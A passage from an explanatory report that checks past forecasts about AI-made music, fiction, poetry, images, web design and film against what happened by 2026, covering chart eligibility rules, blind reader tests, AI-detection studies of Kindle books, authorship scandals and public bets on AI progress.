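| AI song on the Hot 100 in 2026 (Kalshi, May 2026) | 45.4% | Happened, if "Rubberz" counts | 0.30 |
| AI song in the Hot 100's top 20 before 2027 (Metaculus, August 2026) | 26% | Not so far | 0.07 |
| AI song at No. 1 before 2027 (Manifold, June 2026) | 13% | Not so far | 0.02 |
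| AI song at No. 1 by the end of 2026 (Walsh) | 60% | Not so far | 0.36 |
| AI song at No. 1 by the end of 2026 (Fox) | 25% | Not so far | 0.06 |

The last four scores will stand only if nothing changes before the new year, which is likely because old Christmas songs fill much of the upper Hot 100 in December. The crowds have done reasonably well. They doubted that an AI song would reach the top of the chart and were nearly undecided about whether one would appear at all. But five of the six forecasts are about the same chart in the same year, and a single viral song could have changed most of the scores.

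### The new chart rules

In July 2026 the recording industry agreed on two labels for tracks made with AI. A track is "AI-generated" if AI made all of it, or made the lead vocal or a key instrumental part. It is "AI-assisted" if people made most of it and used AI for some elements. The labels are voluntary, and artists, record companies and distributors apply them to their own tracks. The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA, 2026) welcomed them as a way to tell fans how the music was made.

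On 29 July eleven music companies, including Universal, Sony and Warner, proposed using the distinction to decide which songs may chart. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* sets out their six criteria for recordings that involve generative AI:

- the AI service has proper authorisation and is lawful
- people made a substantial part of the recording
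- there is no sign that anyone has manipulated streams or charts
- the recording complies with the law, including copyright and the right to one's own voice
- its release does not breach the AI service's terms
- streaming services tell listeners about the AI where laws or industry standards require it

A day later IFPI (2026), the industry's international federation, began applying the criteria to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It is also working with national groups to extend them to more than 20 other charts, including South Korea's Circle Chart but not Billboard's charts. Under the scheme, an "AI-Generated" tag automatically disqualifies a track (Houghton, 2026, *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*).

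The companies' main reasons were that many AI tools were trained on artists' recordings without permission and that AI tracks often come with fraudulent streams. They also want charts to celebrate human artistry. The first reason is sincere but also serves their interests, since the big three sued Suno and Udio in 2024, Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and all three are licensing AI services of their own. The second is a weaker argument for a rule about AI, because compilers can remove fake streams whoever made the song, and the Australian association already had the power to do so.

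Australia's ban on wholly AI-generated tracks took effect with the chart dated 31 August. It also covers tracks where only the lead vocal is machine-generated, because ARIA (2026) applies the industry's definitions. The ban would exclude Fawaz's "Like a Prayer", and the Korean No. 1 if anyone entered it.

The charts' code of practice, which ARIA (2026) revised that week, still gives their purpose as reporting accurately on what Australians listen to, but it now excludes anything that is not "substantially human created". Annabelle Herd, the association's chief executive, said that the charts would remain a transparent measure of consumption, but that rewarding unlicensed AI output would undercut the business they exist to represent. Her second point may be a good reason for the rule, but it conflicts with the first, because a chart that leaves out the country's fourth most popular local single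 is not a full measure of what people play.

Until August, an AI-generated song in the Australian top ten would have shown that many people were listening to one. Under the new rule, it would also show that nobody had identified it in time. The association can also remove a song retrospectively, change its past positions and ask for a No. 1 award back, so a forecast that was correct one month can become wrong the next. The labels make this problem worse, because an artist who honestly labels an AI-generated song loses its chart place. Fenix Flexin's denials made no difference to who was on the Hot 100, but under rules like Australia's they would have been worth money.

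Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) also criticizes the rules for examining the recording and ignoring the writing. Software can look for traces of AI in a voice or a drum track, but it has much less evidence to work with if a singer records a tune and words that a model wrote. Australia's rules do require human songwriters, but the association would mostly have to take their word for it. The criteria thus block finished recordings made by a machine, which AI Impacts asked for in 2016, but let through machine-written songs recorded by people, which it excluded.

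Forecasters could measure listening with stream counts, as INFER did, but these also depend on platforms. For example, Spotify ended its count for "Heart on My Sleeve" when it removed the song.

### Uploads and listening

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on how much music is made by AI. When it launched its detector in January 2025, it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By April 2026 it was receiving 75,000 a day, or 44% of new uploads, and in June AI uploads outnumbered human ones for the first time, on peak days.

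Listening has grown far less. AI tracks make up 1–3% of streams at Deezer, and removing the fraudulent ones leaves only about 0.15–0.45%. This is a rough lower estimate, because it applies the highest fraud rate Deezer reported, 85% for 2025, to the 2026 share of streams. Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, gave a similar figure in April, saying that AI music made up less than 0.5% of use there. Apple relies on record companies and distributors to declare AI tracks, so his number is probably too low if it comes from their declarations.

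Deezer's detector looks for tracks made entirely by AI, so its figures may miss much of the music that people made with some help from AI. A forecaster couldn't use them to work out how much AI there is in an ordinary hit. For example, a machine supplied the voice on "Like a Prayer", but the record carried a person's name and spent months among Australia's most popular singles.

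## Novels, stories and poems: forecasts against readers and publishers, 2020 to 2026

Forecasts about writing are harder to check than forecasts about songs, because nobody counts machine-made books the way Deezer counts machine-made tracks, and bestseller lists don't label books written with AI. The best evidence on quality comes from blind tests of short pieces. The evidence on sales comes from one large study of Kindle books and a series of scandals in 2026, in which publishers and agents had to decide whether authors had written their own novels.

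### Poems by ChatGPT

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published the best-known test of machine-written poetry in 2024. They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT 3.5 write five more in each poet's style. They used the first five it produced rather than choosing the best. Each of 1,634 participants read ten poems, five by one poet and five imitations of that poet, and said whether a person or a machine had written each.

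The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing. Like Noll's viewers at Bell Labs, they saw a difference but tended to mistake human work for the machine's and the machine's for human work. The five poems they were least likely to credit to a human were all by human poets.

In a second experiment, 696 other people rated the poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Those who knew nothing about who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's higher overall. People rated a poem lower if they believed a machine had written it, regardless of who wrote it.

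Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems are easier to understand. The poems' mood and subject are plain on a first reading, and people who read little poetry may mistake the difficulty of a human poem for a machine's incoherence. Most of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. The result is good evidence that the general public, which mostly does not buy poetry, accepts machine-written poems, but it is little evidence about the critics Simon and Newell had in mind.

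### Imitating celebrated authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a more demanding test of prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Annie Ernaux or Salman Rushdie. Writers and chatbots got the same 20 sample passages, description of the author's style and account of what should happen in the new passage.

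Readers then saw a human passage next to a machine one. They chose the better written passage in some comparisons and the one closer to the author's style in others. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a narrower collection of text) for 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words, leaving out the passages they would use in the test.

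| How often readers chose the machine's passage | Trained writers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbots, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Ordinary chatbots, quality of writing | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, quality of writing | 58% | 70% |

The paper mostly reports odds ratios, which make these gaps look bigger. If readers choose the machine's passage 74% of the time, the odds are 74 to 26 for the machine's passage and 26 to 74 for the human one, and dividing the first by the second gives about 8. The table's percentages for ordinary chatbots are calculated from the published ratios with the same arithmetic. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing among the trained writers, but those writers chose the human passage a little under three times as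 often as the chatbot's.

The fine-tuned model's win is impressive, though the task suited it. The model had trained on everything published by the author it was imitating, while the human writers had 20 samples and were paid $75 a passage to imitate someone else. A 450-word passage also needs no plot, and the researchers thought the models of the time could not keep a long story coherent on their own. The fine-tuned results come from 30 machine passages, one per author, each compared with three human ones.

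In the largest test of 2026, a *New York Times* quiz, more than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which, and 54% preferred the machine's. With so many readers, chance cannot explain the four points above an even split. But everyone judged the same small set of passages, and a different set could have moved the figure either way. The readers also chose to take part. The quiz was a weaker experiment than the 2025 study, although much bigger, but its result agrees with what that study found among ordinary readers.

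### Why trained writers disagreed with everyone else

The trained writers agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. When judging the quality of ordinary chatbots' prose, the writers scored 0.41 for agreement and the general readers 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Differences in taste explain some of this gap, since people without a shared training like different things.

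The researchers ran every passage through Pangram, a program trained to tell human text from AI text. The more strongly Pangram rated a passage as machine-written, the less often the trained writers chose it, while the general readers' choices hardly varied with the rating. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. Stock images that trained writers have met hundreds of times in years of workshops may seem vivid to other readers.

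Fine-tuning removed most of the clichés, and the trained writers then switched to preferring the machine's passages, though by a smaller margin than other readers. Prejudice is unlikely to explain their earlier verdict, because they didn't know which passages were the machine's in either round.

Forecasts depend on which group judges the writing. Bestsellers depend on general readers, who already slightly preferred the output of ordinary chatbots from 2024, while literary prizes depend on juries of people more like the 28.

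### "Shy Girl"

In March 2026, publishers faced the problem publicly with "Shy Girl", a horror novel by Mia Ballard about a woman whom a man keeps as his pet. Ballard self-published it in February 2025. Hachette, one of the world's biggest publishers, then published it in Britain and scheduled an American edition for May 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports that early reviews were positive and that the book had thousands of ratings on Goodreads before many readers began to object.

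One reader made a three-hour YouTube video arguing that *Shy Girl* was AI slop. The AI detector Pangram scored the book as 78% AI, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). *The New York Times* took its evidence to Hachette, which cancelled the American edition a day later and dropped the British one too. Somers (2026) reported the decision to the book trade on 20 March in *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated*.

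Hachette said it had investigated for weeks and that it requires authors to submit original work and disclose any use of AI. Ballard denies using AI herself. Futurism reports that she blames an editor she had hired to go over the book. If she is right, only the editor knows how much of the novel a machine wrote.

The case is awkward evidence for any forecaster, because an established publisher and many readers accepted the book when they thought a person had written it, but the publisher withdrew it once it thought otherwise. Porter and Machery's second experiment had shown a similar pattern on a smaller scale.

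### Fourteen thousand Kindle books

Scandals show that AI text can get past a publisher, but not how often AI text is used. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, estimated how common it is in self-published genre fiction on Amazon, such as romance, fantasy and thrillers. They drew a random sample of e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out books that had hardly ever sold, and matched 14,419 of them to daily sales figures from a large publisher. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, which divides it into passages and labels each one.

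| Share of passages flagged | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% ("light") | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% ("substantial") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with substantial AI text were rarer among the genre bestsellers, making up 10% of the top 5% by early sales. But their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and by then they made up 31% of the new arrivals in the top 25s. The researchers built those top 25s from their own sample, so they are not Amazon's charts.

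Other estimates are higher. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research estimating that more than half of Amazon's releases in 2025 contained AI text. That estimate is based on a 1,000-word preview of each book and is not limited to fiction that sells.

In a test on 566,745 texts from 15 fields, the Pangram detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of machine-written ones. If the first rate holds for every passage, a wholly human novel of 300 passages still has about an 11% chance of at least one false flag, so some of the "light" books probably contain no machine-written text. More than 75 false flags in one such novel would be almost impossible if the mistakes are independent. They may not be, because an author whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could be wrongly flagged on page after page.

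The opposite error, counting AI text as human, is probably larger. In the 2025 blind test, an earlier version of Pangram detected 97% of the passages from ordinary chatbots but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Self-published work written with a fine-tuned model would therefore mostly be classified as human in the table.

The scores also don't separate AI-generated from AI-assisted books. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted every passage that Pangram did not label as human-written, so a page that an author drafted and a chatbot polished could count the same as one that a chatbot wrote alone.

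### "Daggermouth"

The paper names no books, but on 27 July 2026 Will Oremus reported in *The Atlantic* that the study had flagged "Daggermouth", a dystopian romance by H. M. Wolfe, at about 60%. Wolfe self-published the novel in December 2025. According to Pan Macmillan's *Tor Bramble have acquired the phenomenal indie author H. M. Wolfe*, that edition sold 30,000 copies and had 22.3 million pages read on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Pan Macmillan bought the English-language rights, and Simon & Schuster won the American rights in a seven-figure auction.

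Wolfe denies using AI, and Simon & Schuster stood by her, with its hardcover coming out the day after the article. *AI book witch hunt* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, collects angry replies from readers on TikTok. Several called the detector faulty and the accusation baseless, and some pointed out that the accused authors were women of colour. The page also includes Oremus's concession that there was no definitive proof, and the opinion of Mohit Iyyer, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, that it is "almost statistically impossible" for a wholly human book to score 60%.

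Iyyer is right if false flags occur at random. But the score is still one program's result for one book, and it cannot distinguish a novel that a chatbot drafted from one that a chatbot edited heavily. Based on public evidence, AI more likely than not had some part in the text, but outsiders cannot tell how large a part.

### Has an AI-written book made the *New York Times* list?

No book that its author or publisher acknowledges as largely AI-written is known to have appeared on the list. "Daggermouth" is the nearest candidate. It was No. 1 in hardcover fiction on the *Publishers Weekly* list (Associated Press, *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW*, 2026) and entered the American independent bookshops' list at No. 10 (Authorlink, 2026). In Britain, Pan Macmillan calls it an instant *Sunday Times* bestseller on its *Daggermouth* page.

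A book that leads the *Publishers Weekly* list would normally be on the *New York Times* list as well, though the newspaper uses its own sales reports and rules. The 9 August edition of New York Times' *Hardcover Fiction Bestsellers* (2026) can't show whether this book made the list, because it ranks sales for the week to 25 July, three days before the hardcover went on sale. Even a place on the list would settle a forecast about machine authorship only if a machine wrote most of the book.

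Other books containing AI text may have gone unnoticed. None of the 14,419 Kindle titles told buyers whether it contained any. Amazon has required self-publishers to disclose AI-generated text to it since 2023, but it does not pass this information on to buyers. Brooke Warner, who runs She Writes Press, asks authors about AI when they submit. In *Book Publishing Doesn't Know What It Thinks About AI—and It Shows*, she writes that people ignore the question or lie, and admits that an author who tells the truth will probably not get published.

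The penalty for being suspected of using AI has become severe. Two days after the *Atlantic* article, the crime writer Jerry Falade lost his agent and a $2.4 million deal because the agency could no longer vouch for how his manuscript was written. The News International's *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing* (2026) reports that Thelyson Orelien, whose French-language novel had won an award and sold well, wrote to the press in October to deny using AI. He admitted to past plagiarism. In November Kathryn O'Connor Mertens offered drafts and handwritten notes as proof that she had written her novel, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Drafts like hers are better evidence than a denial, because a dishonest author would also deny using AI.

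### What it means for a machine to "write a bestseller"

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of a machine writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049. If "Daggermouth" made the list and a machine wrote most of it, this happened in less than a third of the predicted time. Neither condition has been established, and the forecast is also unclear on several other points.

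Forecasts about machine-written books are hard to judge partly because people edit the output to different degrees. A person can give a chatbot a one-line premise and publish what comes back. Perhaps more commonly, a person plans the plot, asks for one scene at a time, rejects most of the results and rewrites the rest. Most people would call the first book machine-written. The second resembles the way Xenakis and Cope composed music with computers, and critics gave the composers the credit. A forecast that "a machine will write a bestseller" could come true years earlier if books of the second kind count.

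Selection by readers matters as much. About 2,900 books in the Kindle sample had substantial AI text, and they cost almost nothing to produce. The most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies, while most of the others sold very little. One producer, known as Coral Hart, reportedly released more than 200 romances under 21 names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or some 250 a book. One bestseller in several thousand attempts is still a bestseller written by a machine, but someone who heard the forecast in 2016 probably expected a higher success rate.

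Sales also depend on promotion. A publisher that has paid seven figures for a novel will print and promote it heavily, and enthusiasts on TikTok can add just as much publicity. The *Times* list leaves out e-books that only one shop sells, and Amazon requires self-publishers who put an e-book in Kindle Unlimited to sell it nowhere else. Most of the books in which AI text is most common therefore can't reach the e-book rankings, however many people read them. A forecast would be a fairer test of the writing if it specified a number of copies sold and how much of the text a person may write.

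### A bet on Pulitzer-calibre books

Other forecasts used literary prizes as the standard. Actually winning one is a poor test, since the Pulitzer for fiction goes to an American author and a program can't be one. Hammond's failed 2011 forecast was about winning an actual Pulitzer, but later forecasters have mostly required only work good enough to win.

On 30 December 2024 Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, made a public bet about ten tasks with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry. If a panel of judges finds that AI systems could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

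One task is to write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction" with little or no human involvement. Another is to write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition, and a third is to make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The remaining seven include following the plot of a new film and writing legal briefs without inventing cases.

The terms favour Marcus heavily. Leaving aside any pleasure in the argument, Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks his chance p of winning satisfies

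2,000 × p > 20,000 × (1 − p)

which means p above 91%. He may have been that confident, or he may have thought the publicity worth a possible donation. The bet doesn't oblige him to believe in machine-written Pulitzer books, however. AI can fail two tasks out of ten, so it needs only one of the three that call for prize-winning work, provided it manages all the others.

The clause about human involvement makes the writing tasks much harder than anything in the blind tests, where people supplied the plot of each passage and the samples to imitate. The word "calibre" leaves the result to the judges' taste. The book task also requires both fiction and non-fiction, so a judge could decide that a fine novel alone is not enough. With thirteen months to go, no machine-written book has the critical support that would make the judges' decision easy.

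Rie Qudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, said that about 5% of her novel came word for word from a chatbot. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize has faced allegations of AI use. In *A Tale of Two Seven-Figure Deals (and the Response to AI Allegations)*, Holloway counts those allegations, along with "Shy Girl", as forerunners of the summer's scandals. Neither prize case comes close to meeting Marcus and Brundage's terms.

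In the Kindle study, researchers counted phrases of five words or more that also occur in a handful of existing books but nowhere in a vast snapshot of the internet. Such phrases made up 41.6% of the text in bestsellers with substantial AI text, 37.2% in self-published bestsellers with no detected AI text, and 19.1% in books that had won or been nominated for major literary awards. Most of the gap between the AI bestsellers and the award-winning and nominated books therefore comes from the genre rather than from the use of AI.

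### The panel's 23%

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of more than 300 specialists it surveys regularly. An early survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer.

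The institute first reported that the experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Critics pointed out that panelists had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened. The institute corrected its summary, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

The two statements can mean very different things. If every panelist is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid", because some people always see rapid progress, the average answer is 23%, yet nobody expects the whole panel to agree that rapid progress happened. If every panelist instead sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, the average is still 23%, but it is now the probability that the panel will choose "rapid".

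The truth is probably in between, and simple assumptions show roughly how large the error could be. If 70% of the panel would choose "rapid" in a world of rapid progress and 10% would choose it in any other, an expected share of 23% implies a probability of rapid progress of about 22%. If the figures were 60% and 18%, the implied probability would be about 12%. So the original headline figure could have been nearly right or almost double what it should have been.

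Neither version is a forecast about novels. The panelists were to pick the closest of three descriptions, so in 2030 one could choose "rapid" because of astonishing progress in science without having read a good book by a machine, while another who admired such a book could choose "moderate" because research had gone slowly. To learn what the experts expect of fiction, the institute would have to ask about it separately.

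## Pictures, design, film and games: forecasts against results, 2014 to 2026

The best-documented bet about machine-made pictures depended only on whether a picture showed everything in its description, so its judges did not have to rely on taste, as judges of a "Pulitzer-calibre" novel do.

### Five scenes and a deadline

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, made the bet in June 2022 with a reader called Vitor. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into pictures. It drew well but muddled descriptions with several parts. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, most of the shapes and colours appeared, but in the wrong arrangement. The model lacked what AI researchers call compositionality, the ability to combine known parts as a description requires.

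Alexander expected such errors to disappear with "a few months of future research". Vitor replied that a program would need an internal model of the world to avoid them. He called the problem "AI-complete", which roughly means that solving it would take a machine with general intelligence. They staked $100. Alexander gives the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025 they would ask the best image generator available for five pictures:

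- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox with lipstick on
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

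The model would generate ten pictures of each scene. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five scenes, at least one picture was right "in every particular". If the two men disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

This rule is strict about each picture but lenient about how often the model succeeds. If a model draws a scene correctly with probability q, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right is

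1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

For q = 10%, that comes to 65%. If its attempts were independent, a model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would still win the whole bet about 77% of the time. So the bet tested whether a machine could draw such scenes at all. A customer would also want to know how many attempts it took.

### An early claim of victory

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won his bet, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Imagen, a Google model not yet open to the public, got three scenes right and DALL-E 2 got none. Imagen rejected requests for people, so he asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer.

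Alexander's readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that hires people to rate the output of AI models, tested his claim. It first showed raters sample pictures and asked them to guess the descriptions. Nobody mentioned a bell on a tail, lipstick or a farmer. Ten raters then judged the pictures against the real descriptions. Nine approved the best cat picture, but they split evenly over the best llama, partly because the bell looked more like a globe. Most of the basketballs looked orange to them. Surge AI concluded that only the cat had passed and that the bet should stay open. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

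He had graded his own forecast, as Kurzweil did, and had similarly given himself the benefit of every doubt. But he let outsiders check the grade, and he accepted theirs. The later rounds went like this:

| Date | Model | Scenes passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
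| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) records 85 forecasters and a community estimate of 90% that a model would satisfy Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, by the end of 2023. None did, which gives a Brier score of 0.81. Prediction market users had put the chance at 62%, for a score of 0.38, and some were furious with Chen. Chen explained in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly nine times out of ten but could not draw a bell on a tail or a key in a beak.

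In June 2025 GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then drew ChatGPT's pictures, got all five scenes right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he counted the basketball as red only after allowing for a yellow tint over the whole picture. Vitor also conceded, but with a complaint. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander admitted that he had altered the terms to suit the models' limits and announced victory, twice, without consulting Vitor, and he apologised. His account of the bet, published shortly before, had said that he and Vitor agreed to the robots.

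Alexander's bet was a good forecast. His original hunch of "a few months" was much worse, since even by his own lenient scoring no later model passed until December 2024, about 30 months after his guess.

### Had machines mastered it?

Gary Marcus, who made the bet with Brundage about Pulitzer-calibre books, had argued for years that models like these lack compositionality. He agreed that Alexander had won. But Alexander began his victory post by saying he had bet that AI would "master" compositionality, and the terms required much less. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. It failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a prompt it failed, about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and the raven from the first scene.

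Marcus suspected that the famous prompts had got into the training data, a reasonable worry about any test that has been public for three years. But that explains little of GPT-4o's success. Alexander pointed out that the model could draw new scenes of about the same difficulty, and Marcus himself had seen it handle a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee.

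Marcus then predicted that failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That is a year away, and the models have improved a good deal. Willison (2026) posted a picture from OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a police car chases a pelican on a bicycle, an astronaut rides the pelican, and a horse rides the astronaut. Marcus had called his 2022 essay on the subject *Horse Rides Astronaut* because models at the time put the astronaut on top even when asked for the reverse. The new picture has faults, such as the astronaut's gripping toes, so whether failures are "easy to find" will probably depend on how hard a scene the judge asks for.

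### Fifty pictures without labels

Drawing what someone asked for is different from drawing something people like. Alexander tested the second in autumn 2024 with an online quiz. About 11,000 people looked at fifty pictures, roughly half by people and half by AI, and judged which were which. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

That figure depends heavily on the choice of pictures. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* that he took the AI pictures mostly from skilled hobbyists and left out any with garbled text, misshapen hands or the glossy look people associate with DALL-E. Among human works he avoided legible text, tangled poses and pop art, which would have given the answer away. The selection was sensible because he wanted to know whether people could detect AI by subtle differences of style and quality. People would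 do better than 60% on ordinary AI pictures.

Most errors came from judging pictures by their style. With equal numbers of human and AI pictures, people would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century-looking ones human, but only 31% of the digital ones. They thought a human had made every Impressionist picture except the one real example, a Gauguin. Noll's viewers at Bell Labs made a similar mistake in the 1960s, when they assumed the tidier picture was the computer's.

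Alexander also asked participants for their favourite pictures. The two most popular were AI-generated, as were six of the top ten. Among the 1,278 people who said they loathed AI art, the top two were also AI-generated, as were five of the top ten. The popularity of Impressionism explains part of this, because most of the Impressionist pictures happened to be AI-generated. When the Impressionist pictures are excluded, the top two were human-made and four of the top ten were AI-generated.

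Professional artists scored 66%, and those who also hated AI art scored 68%. The gap between experts and the public is narrower than the one Chakrabarty and colleagues found for prose, perhaps because Alexander had removed the flaws that artists notice first. Five people got 49 out of 50, which luck cannot explain. People took the average AI picture for human 40% of the time, and Alexander wrote that AI artists had therefore passed the Turing test with room to spare, since Turing had recommended a threshold of 30%. Turing gave that figure as a forecast about five-minute conversations and never proposed it as a pass mark for paintings. The quiz shows that by 2024 ordinary viewers often took well-chosen AI pictures for human work, which none of the forecasts in the expert surveys had covered.

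### Websites that design themselves

In October 2014 a San Francisco start-up called The Grid began taking advance payments for "AI websites that design themselves", which it told customers to expect in 2015. It promised that customers could upload text and photographs, and the software would crop the photographs around faces, pick matching colours, arrange the page and keep adjusting it towards a goal such as more sales.

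The product arrived late and disappointed many of the people who had paid for it. The software chose from layouts that designers had prepared and fitted the content to them by rule, so the sites tended to look alike. Customers had few ways to request corrections. A shop owner, for example, could not simply ask for the opening hours to be at the top. The company eventually stopped communicating, and the service disappeared.

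The Grid was about a decade early. By 2025 tools such as Figma Make, Lovable and v0 could turn a typed description into a working site and then change it on request, and chatbots now do the same. Language models let these tools interpret a customer's instructions, which The Grid could not do. The tools still do not quite fulfil the slogan, because somebody says what the site is for, looks at the result and asks for changes. Sites that keep redesigning themselves unattended are unusual in 2026.

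The Grid's forecast was also an advertisement. A company that asks for money in advance has a strong reason to announce the earliest date it can defend. Hammond was likewise promoting his own software when he predicted it would win a Pulitzer.

### LeCun and the week of Sora

The best-known misjudgement about film came from a sceptic. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, spoke at a conference in Dubai in February 2024, according to the programme on World Governments Summit's *Dr. Yann LeCun* (2024). He said there that training a model to predict what comes next, the method behind chatbots, did not work for video. Days later, on 15 February, OpenAI unveiled Sora, a model that turned a short description into a realistic video. Clips of LeCun's remark spread as an example of a prediction that had failed within the week.

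OpenAI had shown less than the excitement suggested. Sora's clips lasted up to a minute, but the company had picked them and had not let the public try the model. Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora has left AI experts either enthused or skeptical*, reported experts' reservations on this point, along with ordinary TikTok users' alarm. Still, even selected clips showed what Sora could produce, and anyone who had understood LeCun to mean that no such clip was coming had been misled.

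LeCun answered that he had been talking about a different problem, how a machine might learn the way the world works. His argument starts from the difference between words and pictures. A language model that predicts the next word can give a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 candidates. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Even a colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible frames has more than 470,000 digits. A model that must make a single guess will tend to average the possibilities. If a ball might roll left or right, the model predicts a faint smear in both places.

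Sora avoided the smear by using diffusion. The model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, until it arrives at one clean video among the many that would fit the description. LeCun replied that this is enough for making films but not for understanding. In a post quoted by the headset maker Vive, he wrote that a video generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed". A robot about to push a cup has to predict what will probably happen to that cup. Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry* quotes him calling pixel generation "wasteful and doomed to failure" for that purpose.

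LeCun was probably not changing his claim after the fact. In the same week as Sora, Meta published V-JEPA, a model built on his ideas that predicts an abstract summary of the hidden parts of a video instead of generating their pixels, so he already distinguished between the two. He also kept making the claim after Sora. In slides for a Harvard talk in late March, LeCun (2024) still maintained that generative prediction suits only text and other discrete data, and on a World Economic Forum panel he called predicting what happens next in a video intractable. Sora therefore did not refute the claim as he interpreted it, and whether video models learn physics is still in dispute. But "it doesn't work for video" is a careless way to state a claim about robots, and listeners could fairly take it as a claim about video.

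### Russo's two years

Joe Russo, who co-directed *Avengers: Endgame*, had erred in the other direction. At a film festival in April 2023 he described a person coming home after a rough day and asking a streaming service for a romantic comedy starring themselves and Marilyn Monroe. The service would produce a competent 90-minute film on the spot. Asked how many years it would be before AI could create a movie, he replied "Two years?", according to JOE.ie. Headlines dropped the question mark and presented his answer as a forecast of fully AI-made films by 2025.

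On the weakest reading, the forecast came true in time. *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, an animated feature that its maker said cost $405, came out in the summer of 2024, and *Where the Robots Grow*, an 87-minute animation from a small British studio, followed that October. *Love You*, a romance in the Indian language Kannada with AI-generated performers, reached cinemas in 2025. None of the three found a large audience. In all of them people chose the story, wrote prompts and assembled thousands of short clips, much as Hiller and Isaacson had assembled the *Illiac Suite* from the ILLIAC's output.

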